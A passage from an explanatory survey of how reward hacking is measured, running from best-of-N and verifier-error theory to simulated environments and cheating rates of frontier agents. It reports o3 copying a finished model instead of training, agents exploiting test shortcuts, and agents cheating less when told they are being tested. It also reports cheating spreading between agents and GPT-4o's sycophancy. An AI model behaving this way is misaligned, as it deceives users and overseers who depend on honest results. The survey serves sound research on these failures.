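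Both trends can hold on the same prompt. Suppose, for example, that 2 percent of the answers are good. The reward model accepts all of these and 5 percent of the bad ones, and the top-scoring answer is equally likely to be any of the accepted answers.

| Selected answer | N = 1 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2% | 26% |
| Bad, but accepted | 5% | 64% |
| Bad, and flagged as bad | 93% | 10% |

The user is now 13 times as likely to get a good answer. But the system used to flag most of its bad answers, and now it marks most of them as good.

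So the two studies are compatible. Both define difficulty almost identically, by how rarely the model succeeds (Rho and Lee use a cutoff of 5 percent), but they measure different outcomes. Li and colleagues count right answers to mathematics questions and compare the result with majority voting, while Rho and Lee count bad reviews that pass a threshold and compare the result with a single draw. A false acceptance does no extra harm if the system shows the user its top answer whatever the score, but it matters when the system could have declined to answer or passed the question to a person.

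Rho and Lee's stricter threshold reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, and the mean gold reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. However, the system accepted 66 percent of its acceptable answers, down from 95 percent.

### The curve for a single prompt

Khalaf and colleagues work out what best-of-N does to the true reward when the distribution of answers is fixed, as it is for one prompt. Rank all the model's possible answers by proxy score, and let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. Best-of-N selects percentile u with density N × u^(N−1), so

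expected true reward = ∫₀¹ r(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight moves toward the top percentiles. In the limit, the effect on the prompt is the true reward of the highest-scoring answers minus the average true reward of all answers. Heavy selection therefore ends below baseline when those top answers are worse than average.

They describe four possible shapes for the curve and tie each to how r(u) behaves at its two ends.

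| Regime | True reward as N grows | r(u) near the lowest scores | r(u) near the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises | not falling | not falling |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | rising | falling |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | falling | rising |
| Immediate decline | falls | not rising | not rising |

Khalaf and colleagues call the underlying theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although hacking is only one of the four regimes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a more cautious and better reading, that an imperfect proxy does not by itself force any one shape.

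The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it assumes only that the true reward is bounded but concludes that the curve has at most one turning point. Suppose a prompt's answers are ranked by proxy reward, and the bottom half have a true reward of 0. Answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good and worth 1. Those between the 90th and 99th percentiles are empty flattery, worth 0, and the top 1 percent are excellent, worth 1.

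| N | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

This curve rises, falls well below its starting level and rises again. The proof fails because it applies a result about averaging a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The conclusion does hold if r(u) has at most one turning point. That may be a reasonable assumption for many prompts, but it concerns how the proxy fails, and someone would have to check it.

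Another problem with the rule about the two ends is that it describes a curve starting near N = 0, while real sampling starts at N = 1. Suppose r(u) climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the scores and then falls steadily back to 0. The expected true reward drops from 0.50 with one sample to 0.37 with two, so results for this prompt get worse as soon as a second sample is added. The table still labels the case reward hacking, with an initial rise.

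Khalaf and colleagues' experiments do not show how common each regime is. In one, which used a single prompt (a Reddit post to summarize), they deliberately reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the best 5 to 20 percent of the summaries. The experiment confirms that such a fault makes the true reward rise and then fall. Their larger experiment used learned proxies, which are more realistic, but its curves are averages over prompts.

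The same weighting gives an exact condition for whether best-of-N makes a behavior more common on a given prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies it to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophantic answers become more common if the average of u^(N−1) is higher among them than among the other answers. For large N, this depends almost entirely on which kind of answer fills the top percentiles. The paper also tests a related condition for light optimization and finds that it holds for "a nontrivial fraction of prompts", which an average rate of sycophancy could not have shown.

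### Averages with a shape of their own

Even if every prompt's curve has at most one turning point, the mean curve can have more. For example, one prompt might have good answers only between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and another only in the top 1 percent. As N grows, the true reward on the first prompt rises and then falls, while on the second it rises steadily. The mean of the two curves rises, falls and rises again, and is exactly half the curve in the table of expected rewards.

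Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied a real case in which an average curve has a different shape from every curve that goes into it. A model attempts each problem repeatedly, and a perfect checker counts the problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. The effect of averaging is easier to see here because there is no faulty proxy and performance does not decline.

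If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this on each of 128 MATH problems, using answers from the Pythia family of models. But averaged over the problems, the negative logarithm of the success rate followed a power law in k, which falls much more slowly than an exponential.

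The average failure rate declines slowly because of the hardest problems. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10 percent after 9 attempts and 1 percent after 99. A problem with p = 0.5 has a failure rate of only 0.2 percent after 9 attempts. After 99 attempts, more than 99 percent of the remaining failures come from the 5 percent of problems with p below 0.05, so the average gives almost no information about the other problems.

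Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. They found the same pattern in attempts to get frontier models to comply with 159 harmful requests, except with Llama 3 8B. Every request succeeded against that model within the sampling budget, so it had no group of very resistant prompts, and its average curve fell faster than a power law.

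In this setting, each problem must follow an exponential, so researchers can infer how many very hard problems there are from the exponent of the average. They do not know what form each prompt's overoptimization curve must take, so they can infer far less about single prompts from the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the average.

Data on individual problems can also improve predictions of the average. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent from the distribution of single-attempt success rates instead of fitting a line to the average curve. On synthetic data where the true exponent was known, this reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten.

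### Hacked answers in training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze reinforcement learning against an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. They assume that the check accepts every right answer, so its only errors are wrong answers that pass, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks (the hacked share). The proxy reward is then p, and the true reward is the share of right answers, p × (1 − q).

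Training raises p. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls at some point in training if and only if, at some moment,

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

A model can produce more correct answers even as the hacked share of its accepted answers grows. Suppose the check accepts 60 percent of answers and a fifth of those are hacks. If acceptance rises by one point and the hacked share stays the same, correctness rises by 0.8 points. Correctness falls only if the hacked share also rises by more than about 1.3 points.

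Two effects, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias and leakage, determine whether the hacked share grows. Hack bias is the pull toward more hacks from those the check already accepts, and it is proportional to their share. Leakage depends on whether the change that favors right answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over right answers. It can be negative, in which case it counteracts the hack bias.

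Moya and colleagues' simplest example has one prompt with one right answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. The hacked share grows if the hack is currently more likely than the right answer and shrinks if it is less likely. With separate scores for each prompt, the same check would raise the hacked share on a prompt that starts at 60 percent hacks and lower it on one that starts at 40 percent. They also varied the initial hacked share in a simulation with a somewhat richer model. Correctness improved when the initial share was 10 percent, rose and then fell when it was 30 percent, and fell throughout when it was 50 percent.

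They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples. Of these, 30 percent were right, 30 percent were hacks and 40 percent were answers that the check would reject. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4 percent of answers on test prompts, and 2.2 percent were right.

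This average is low enough to show that the model got worse on most individual prompts. If it started out right about 30 percent of the time on every prompt, at most about 7 percent of prompts can have ended at that level or higher.

### When the overall trend reverses

Less extreme averages leave much more room for individual prompts to differ from the average. The overall hacked share is especially easy to misread because it gives more weight to prompts on which the check accepts more answers, and those weights shift during training. Moya and colleagues write that "an aggregate trend need not hold at every prompt".

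Suppose two prompts are equally common. On prompt A, the check accepts 80 percent of answers throughout training, and none are hacks. On prompt B, half the accepted answers are hacks, and training raises the acceptance rate from 20 to 80 percent.

| | Accepted | Hacked share | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, before and after | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Prompt B, before | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Prompt B, after | 80% | 50% | 40% |
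| Both prompts, before | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Both prompts, after | 80% | 25% | 60% |

The overall hacked share rose from 10 to 25 percent, although it stayed the same on each prompt. Correctness rose on one prompt and did not fall on the other. A developer watching the hacked share would conclude that training was making the model more likely to hack, when it had only increased prompt B's share of the accepted answers. The developer would still have some reason for concern, because hacks grew from 5 to 20 percent of all answers, and a wrong answer that passes a check may do more damage than one that fails it.

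The opposite error is also possible, because the share of accepted answers that are hacks can rise on every prompt but fall overall. Suppose that before training, the check accepts 20 percent of answers on prompt A, none of which are hacks, and 80 percent on prompt B, half of which are hacks. After training, it accepts 90 percent on A, of which 5 percent are hacks, and 20 percent on B, of which 60 percent are hacks. The hacked share has risen on both prompts but fallen from 40 to 15 percent overall. Average acceptance and average correctness have also risen, although the share of right answers on B has dropped from 40 to 8 percent.

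Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It cannot happen to the population average of per-instance effects, because each prompt's weight stays fixed. If correctness falls on every prompt, the average falls too. A reversal requires either a ratio whose weights change, such as the hacked share, or a different mix of prompts in the two measurements.

Measuring correctness on each prompt requires more than the training logs. Moya and colleagues compare two scenarios, one in which every accepted answer is right and another in which some are hacks. The check gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same answers, updates and logs. A monitor that uses only those logs must therefore raise an alarm in both scenarios or in neither, and sorting the logs by prompt does not help. They also prove that no automatic correction based only on the logs is guaranteed to reduce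 hacks without reducing right answers.

These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of errors. A person who knows the task can often exclude some patterns, and would notice, for instance, that checking two digits gives little information about the others. Direct information about correctness also helps. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, after which 95.2 percent of the model's test answers were correct. They caution that this success is again an average over prompts, and that correctness may still have fallen on some of them.

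## Simulated environments sampled in large numbers or built by hand

In a simulated environment, the experimenter writes the true reward and can compute it exactly. She can also generate thousands of environments and count those in which the proxy fails. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) did this and reports a drop in true reward in 19.3 percent of cases. Other researchers have used a handful of detailed simulators and written the proxies by hand. In both kinds of study, an instance is one environment with its true reward and its proxy.

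### Thousands of small decision problems

Karwowski and colleagues used environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent's reward depends on the state it enters.

| Family | How it works | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | the agent moves around a square grid, and two opposite corners end the run | 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 |
| Cliff | a grid with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent at the edge may slip | 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 |
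| Random | each action leads to a randomly drawn mix of next states | 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions |
| Tree | each action leads down a branch, and half the leaves end the run while the rest return to the root | 2 to 9 levels |

They drew the rewards at random too. In most environments, a state that ends the run gives a reward between 0 and 1, and every other state gives a penalty of up to 1. Falling off a cliff gives a penalty of up to 5. Some grids also contain a path on which moving carries no penalty. They then set between 10 and 90 percent of the values to zero and varied how much the agent discounts later rewards.

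For each environment they drew two such reward functions, R₀ and R₁. R₀ is the true reward, and the proxies are mixtures of the two:

proxy = (1 − t) × R₀ + t × R₁

At t = 0 the proxy equals the true reward, and at t = 1 it is a separately drawn reward. Each run used ten proxies. The distance between a proxy and the true reward is an angle, which is zero if both rank all policies in the same order.

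They varied optimization pressure in two ways, each controlled by a number α. In the first, the agent earns the proxy reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. In the second, it picks each action with probability proportional to e^(value/α), where the value assumes the agent plays optimally afterward. A large α makes the agent behave almost randomly, and a small one makes it nearly optimal for the proxy. They defined pressure as e^(−α), which lies between 0 and 1, and tested 27 levels from 0.01 to 0.99.

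They rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and measured

drop = highest true reward at any pressure − true reward at full pressure

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) reversed the two terms in this definition in the first version of their paper. The final version corrects the main definition but keeps the reversed form in an appendix. The drop could never be positive with the terms reversed, yet both versions count a run when the drop is above zero. The figures here therefore calculate the drop as the peak minus the end.

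Of 30,400 data points, 19.3 percent had a positive drop from the peak. This percentage doesn't measure how often true reward fell below the baseline, which here is the true reward of an agent that acts at random. It also doesn't measure average harm, since a drop of 0.001 counts as much as a drop of 0.9.

Most of the drops were small, and their sizes followed a roughly exponential distribution. In a follow-up experiment on random environments, the fitted average drop at a discount factor of 0.9 was about 1 percent of the range between the worst and best policies. The paper's introduction says that the effect occurs "with high probability", which overstates the result, since four cases in five did not show it. Its later description, "common (albeit not universal)", fits the data better.

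### Why one run drops and another does not

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops with the same geometric picture as Skalse and colleagues, in which each policy is a point and each reward rises steadily in one direction. The points the agent can reach form a solid with flat faces. Suppose training moves the policy in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy's own direction, so the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90 degrees.

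Eventually the path hits a face and has to slide along it. Say the true reward points 30 degrees away from the proxy, and the face turns the path 70 degrees away from the proxy. In two dimensions, the true reward can lie on either side of the proxy's direction:

- If it lies on the side away from the path, it is 100 degrees from the path. Each unit of movement raises the proxy by 0.34 and lowers the true reward by 0.17.
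- If it lies on the same side as the path, it is only 40 degrees away and rises by 0.77.

If the face had turned the path by only 40 degrees, the angle between the path and the true reward would have been at most 70 degrees, and the true reward would have kept rising in either case. Whether the true reward drops during a run therefore depends on the angle between the rewards, the shape of the reachable set and which faces the path meets. The proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases along the path, so each new face tends to leave the path less aligned with the proxy, which makes a drop more likely as pressure rises.

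This account gives a stopping rule for a single environment. If the designer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, she should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its gain in the interior. For 30 degrees, the threshold is half the interior gain. In the example, she would continue along the 40-degree face, where the gain is 0.77, and stop at the 70-degree face, where it is 0.34. She would stop there even if the true reward were about to rise, because she cannot tell which side of the proxy the true reward is on.

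The rule guarantees that no true reward within θ declines, so the guarantee applies to each instance rather than to an average. In the experiments, the rule prevented a drop in every case. But the guarantee requires an upper limit on θ, which depends on the unknown true reward. If the designer sets the limit too low, the drop can be as large as it would be without the rule.

The rule also tends to lose true reward, and the average is a poor guide to how much. In random environments, stopping early lost about 10 percent of the true reward on average, but the median loss was about 0.1 percent. A quarter of the cases lost more than 14 percent, and in one case the agent gained 43 percent by stopping. In cliff environments the average loss was 44 percent. Even among runs where true reward would have dropped, the fitted line shows a benefit from stopping early only when the drop exceeds about 0.21,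 a fifth of the whole range. The rule would often be a poor choice for a designer who cares about average true reward, but it makes more sense when any decline is unacceptable.

### What the 19.3 percent depends on

Karwowski and colleagues had no natural population of environments to sample from, so they chose a grid of settings and gave each combination equal weight. Their test of the stopping rule used the same set-up. Random environments made up 35 percent of those in the test, cliffs, ordinary grids and grids with a free path made up 17 percent each, and trees made up 13 percent.

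If drops occurred in 10 percent of random environments and 24.4 percent of the others, the overall rate would be 19.3 percent. The overall rate would be the same if drops occurred in 30 percent of random environments and 13.4 percent of the others. The table shows the prevalence under other mixtures.

| Mixture | Random 10%, others 24.4% | Random 30%, others 13.4% |
|---|---|---|
| As sampled (35% random) | 19.3% | 19.3% |
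| Five types in equal shares (20% random) | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| 80% random | 12.9% | 26.7% |

To apply the figure to warehouse robots, for example, someone would need the rate for each type of environment and the mix of environments those robots face.

The choice of proxies matters at least as much. In the follow-up on random environments, the fitted average drop rose from about 0.5 percent of the range when the proxy was 30 degrees from the true reward to about 3 percent at 90 degrees. Suppose the five proxies nearest the true reward produce a drop in 5 percent of runs and the five farthest in 33.6 percent. The average is again 19.3 percent, but an experimenter who tested only the nearest five would report 5 percent. A proxy at t = 0 can never produce a drop, so adding proxies close to that end moves the average toward zero. Designers do not choose their proxies by mixing the true reward with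 a random one, and it is hard to say where on this scale a typical hand-written reward would fall.

Other settings had smaller effects. Drops were slightly larger for agents that value the future more, and slightly smaller when more of the rewards were zero. The number of states made no significant difference. The number of actions explains less than half a percent of the variation (the correlation is −0.06), although Karwowski and colleagues call its effect surprisingly significant.

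The percentage also depends on what counts as a drop. If drops averaged 0.05 and followed an exponential distribution exactly, only 2.6 percent of all runs would have a drop larger than 0.1. Because the highest pressure tested was 0.99, the experiment would miss any decline that begins above that level.

Sampling error is minor compared with these choices. The ten proxies in each run share an environment and a true reward, so the 30,400 data points come from at most 3,040 independent draws. Even if all ten always behaved alike, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points.

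### Proxies written by hand

For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine proxy rewards for agents in simulators of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose, and in the video game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and checked whether the true reward fell and whether it fell suddenly.

| Simulator | What is wrong with the proxy | True reward falls | Sudden change |
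|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalizes acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | penalizes lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | uses average speed in place of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | gives health too little weight | no | no |
| COVID | ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
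| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Glucose | uses health risk in place of cost | yes | no |

In the traffic case where the reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge the car they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway moved faster, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived. This change would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

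In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political damage from imposing strict rules when few people were visibly ill. In the game, by contrast, larger agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better and scored more points because they got further. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, so the proxy failed in individual cases even though it did well overall.

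Pan and colleagues chose the nine cases, so the five failures among them do not establish a general failure rate of 56 percent. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy included the right terms but weighted them wrongly, and in three of the four where it measured something different. A team that wrote only proxies with wrong weights would have seen far fewer failures in the same simulators.

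The count also depends on the measure of capability. The table lists one Riverraid proxy, which undervalues smooth movement, as harmless. But when the researchers increased training time instead of network size, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether automatic detectors could spot the harmful policies by comparing them with a trusted one. One detector ranked a harmful policy above an acceptable one 89 percent of the time at a traffic bottleneck but only 45 percent in the epidemic, which is no better than guessing. Its average over five cases, 68 percent, would be a poor estimate of its performance in either environment.

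### The same simulators in later studies

Laidlaw and colleagues took three of these simulators and added a chatbot and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. Because they define hacking relative to a base policy, their results show true reward falling below that policy's level, not only dropping from its peak. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. "Restrained" means training on the proxy with a penalty for visiting states and actions that the base policy rarely visits.

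| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, restrained | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward in all five environments, in some cases by a lot. In traffic, the true reward was 25 times as negative as under the base policy. But Laidlaw and colleagues were testing a remedy for reward hacking, so they needed environments in which hacking occurs. The harm in all five reflects how they chose the environments and is not evidence that proxies usually fail.

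Even within one simulator, a result applies to a particular pair of true and proxy rewards. In the glucose simulator, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. Both found a failure, but spending too much to keep a patient healthy is very different from saving money on insulin while the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range.

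A median over five seeds can also hide a failed training run. For one variant of the penalty in traffic, the median true reward was −1.34 thousand, well above the base policy's, but the standard deviation was 22.6 thousand. Since even training on the true reward reached only −0.93 thousand, at least one of the five runs must have ended far below the median. One run near −52 thousand and four near the median would produce that standard deviation, so a developer who trained once with this method might have got a policy almost as bad as one trained on the proxy alone.

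In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the restrained method again in the same five environments, along with their own max-min method, which trains the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

| Environment | Reference policy | Laidlaw's method | Max-min method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
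| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

In the epidemic simulator, Laidlaw's method ended below the reference policy, although Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement. The shortfall disappeared when Liu and colleagues more thoroughly trained the network that estimates how far the agent has moved from the reference policy, and the method then scored −11.06. Whether the method helps or harms in this simulator therefore depends on how well that network is trained.

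The tomato results depend even more on a single setting. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation that the max-min method assumes. For values from 0.2 to 0.6, the true reward was between 6.65 and 8.24, above the reference policy's 5.96. For the other four values, it was at most 1.02. The table above shows the result for 0.4, which they selected for its worst-case performance and which also had the highest true reward of the nine. The share of harmful settings, four out of nine, again depends on the grid that the experimenters chose, and testing more values between 0.2 and 0.6 would make the method look safer.

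Liu and colleagues also combined the two approaches by keeping the simulator fixed and sampling the true reward. In the traffic and epidemic simulators, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights for the true reward at each level of correlation with the proxy, and scored the trained policies under each set. At every level, the trained policies did better on average than the reference policy. They report the mean and the spread, but the same scores would also give the share of true rewards under which a trained policy does worse than the reference policy. That share would measure how common harm is in one realistic simulator, though it would depend on how they drew the weights.

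## Reward hacking recorded in frontier models and deployed products

Experimenters can compute the true reward in a simulator, but nobody can compute it for a commercial model in use. Evaluators instead read transcripts of the model's actions, or have another model read them, and count the runs in which it cheated. That count means little unless readers know how many runs were searched and of what kind. This information is clear for a test suite but usually missing from a report on a single product or a collection of failures.

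### Two test suites, one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published counts for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). HCAST is a broad collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench is a small set of open-ended machine-learning research problems.

| Suite | Runs | Runs with reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 1,087 | 8 | 0.7% |
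| RE-Bench | 128 | 39 | 30% |
| Both, pooled | 1,215 | 47 | 3.9% |

On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. The task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the result. o3 skipped the training and copied a finished reference model to the output location.

The pooled rate of 3.9 percent doesn't match the rate in either suite. It is low because METR ran HCAST tasks more than eight times as often as RE-Bench tasks, and weighting the suites equally would raise it to 16 percent. The RE-Bench rate also averages over tasks that o3 hacked at different rates. If the task that o3 always hacked accounted for 20 of the 128 runs, o3 hacked in about 18 percent of the other 108.

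METR pointed out that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which probably explains much of the gap. The rate of cheating in any suite is roughly the share of tasks with a shortcut the agent can find and use, times the chance that the agent takes it. Some suites deliberately fix that share. *EvilGenie* (2025) lets coding agents read and edit the files that test their work, and withholds up to ten test cases to help expose programs that only memorize the visible ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in realistic terminal tasks so that a program can detect their use. These designs make cheating easier to measure, but they do not show how often shortcuts occur in ordinary work. If an agent takes 60 percent of the shortcuts it meets and one task in 100 has one, it will cheat on 0.6 percent of tasks.

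MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. That is strong evidence about those tasks, but comparing it with the 0.7 percent on HCAST doesn't establish a trend, because both the model and the tasks changed.

### What a mean of 4 percent leaves open

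In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1 percent.

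The lowest score, 0.8 percent, is the share of runs that involved cheating. Faisal describes it as a share of scenarios, which cannot be right because 0.8 percent of the scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario. Very different patterns of cheating can produce the same share of runs.

| Cheating rates in the 25 scenarios | Mean | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% in every scenario | 4% | 4% |
| 20% in five scenarios, 0% in twenty | 4% | 20% |
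| 100% in one scenario, 0% in 24 | 4% | 100% |

A company choosing an agent would expect the first model to cheat occasionally on any kind of job. It could use the last model safely for most jobs, provided it knew which kind to avoid.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private, and the tracker's overview lists one mean for each model. According to Faisal, the published data also include results for each environment. These are more detailed, but they don't always show the result for a single scenario, because the 25 scenarios are spread over 11 environments, an average of more than two each. If an environment had two scenarios, one at 100 percent and the other at zero, its mean would be 50 percent.

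Each scenario can add at most 4 percentage points to the mean, so the mean alone sets a minimum number of scenarios in which a model cheated. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16, because 15 scenarios at 100 percent would give a mean of only 60 percent. Grok 4.7, at 50.9 percent, must have cheated in at least 13, and a model with a score of 4.1 percent must have cheated in at least two.

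Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. The interval may be evidence about whether the cheating was concentrated in one scenario, depending on how Gray Swan calculated it. If Gray Swan repeatedly resampled the scenarios, a model that cheated in only one would have an interval from zero to about 12 percent, so the narrower interval would be evidence against that pattern. If Gray Swan treated all runs as interchangeable, the interval would be the same however the cheating was distributed across scenarios.

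Even a full list of scenario rates would be imprecise. With five runs of a scenario, an agent that cheats 45 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of not cheating in any of them.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks that tempt an agent to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, but its rate was close to 0 percent in almost every environment and very high in two. Opus 5.5 averaged about 30 percent, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's tracker, so whether they are equally honest depends on the test suite.

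In the same post, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs on one honeypot, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the added line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these quick results very tentative, but they are a reason to doubt that a rate measured in an obvious test will carry over to work that doesn't look like one. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which reports four scenarios separately, also found its results sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

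Other agents' behavior can change the rate even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

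So a suite that tests agents one at a time can badly underestimate cheating in a team. Also, if one agent's cheat sets off dozens of others, a network of 256 agents is statistically much closer to a single observation than to 256 independent ones.

### One product and its favorable averages

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The instance here was a whole deployed product, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* on May 2.

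According to the May account, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that users' ratings can favor more agreeable answers.

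Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the evaluations and user trials, a decision it later said was wrong.

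OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI said this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

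The accounts do not establish that the update was good on average and bad in a minority of cases. The user trials measured whether people liked the model, which is close to what the new reward signal was training it to achieve, so a good average in those trials is weak evidence that the update helped people, even on average. The withdrawal does not show that the average effect was harmful either, because OpenAI published neither an estimate of that effect nor the share of conversations that got worse.

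The episode shows that training partly on a proxy can be followed by behavior bad enough to make a company withdraw a product, even when the main quantitative checks look fine. Several changes shipped together, and OpenAI said only that each may have contributed, so the episode does not establish that the thumbs-up signal alone caused the behavior.

The size of the trial may have mattered too. If an update seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 users would include about one such person, who might well give the harmful answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so releasing the same update to all of them would seriously harm about 50,000.

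The expert testers didn't have a rate either, only a sense from particular conversations that something was wrong. OpenAI has since said it will block launches based on such qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. That seems sensible, since the existing metrics were never designed to detect this failure.

### Lists of failures

The best-known example of reward hacking is also a single case, with one game and one proxy. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent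 higher on average than human players.

That is an average of the proxy over plays of one game. The example proves that a reasonable-looking proxy can completely fail to track the goal, but it doesn't show how many other games would produce the same result.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of such cases since 2018. Krakovna and colleagues reported about 60 in *Specification Gaming* (2020). The list includes only agents that satisfied the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, so it leaves out agents that learned what their designers wanted. It can't be used to estimate how often training fails, because 60 failures could come from 100 training projects or from 100,000.

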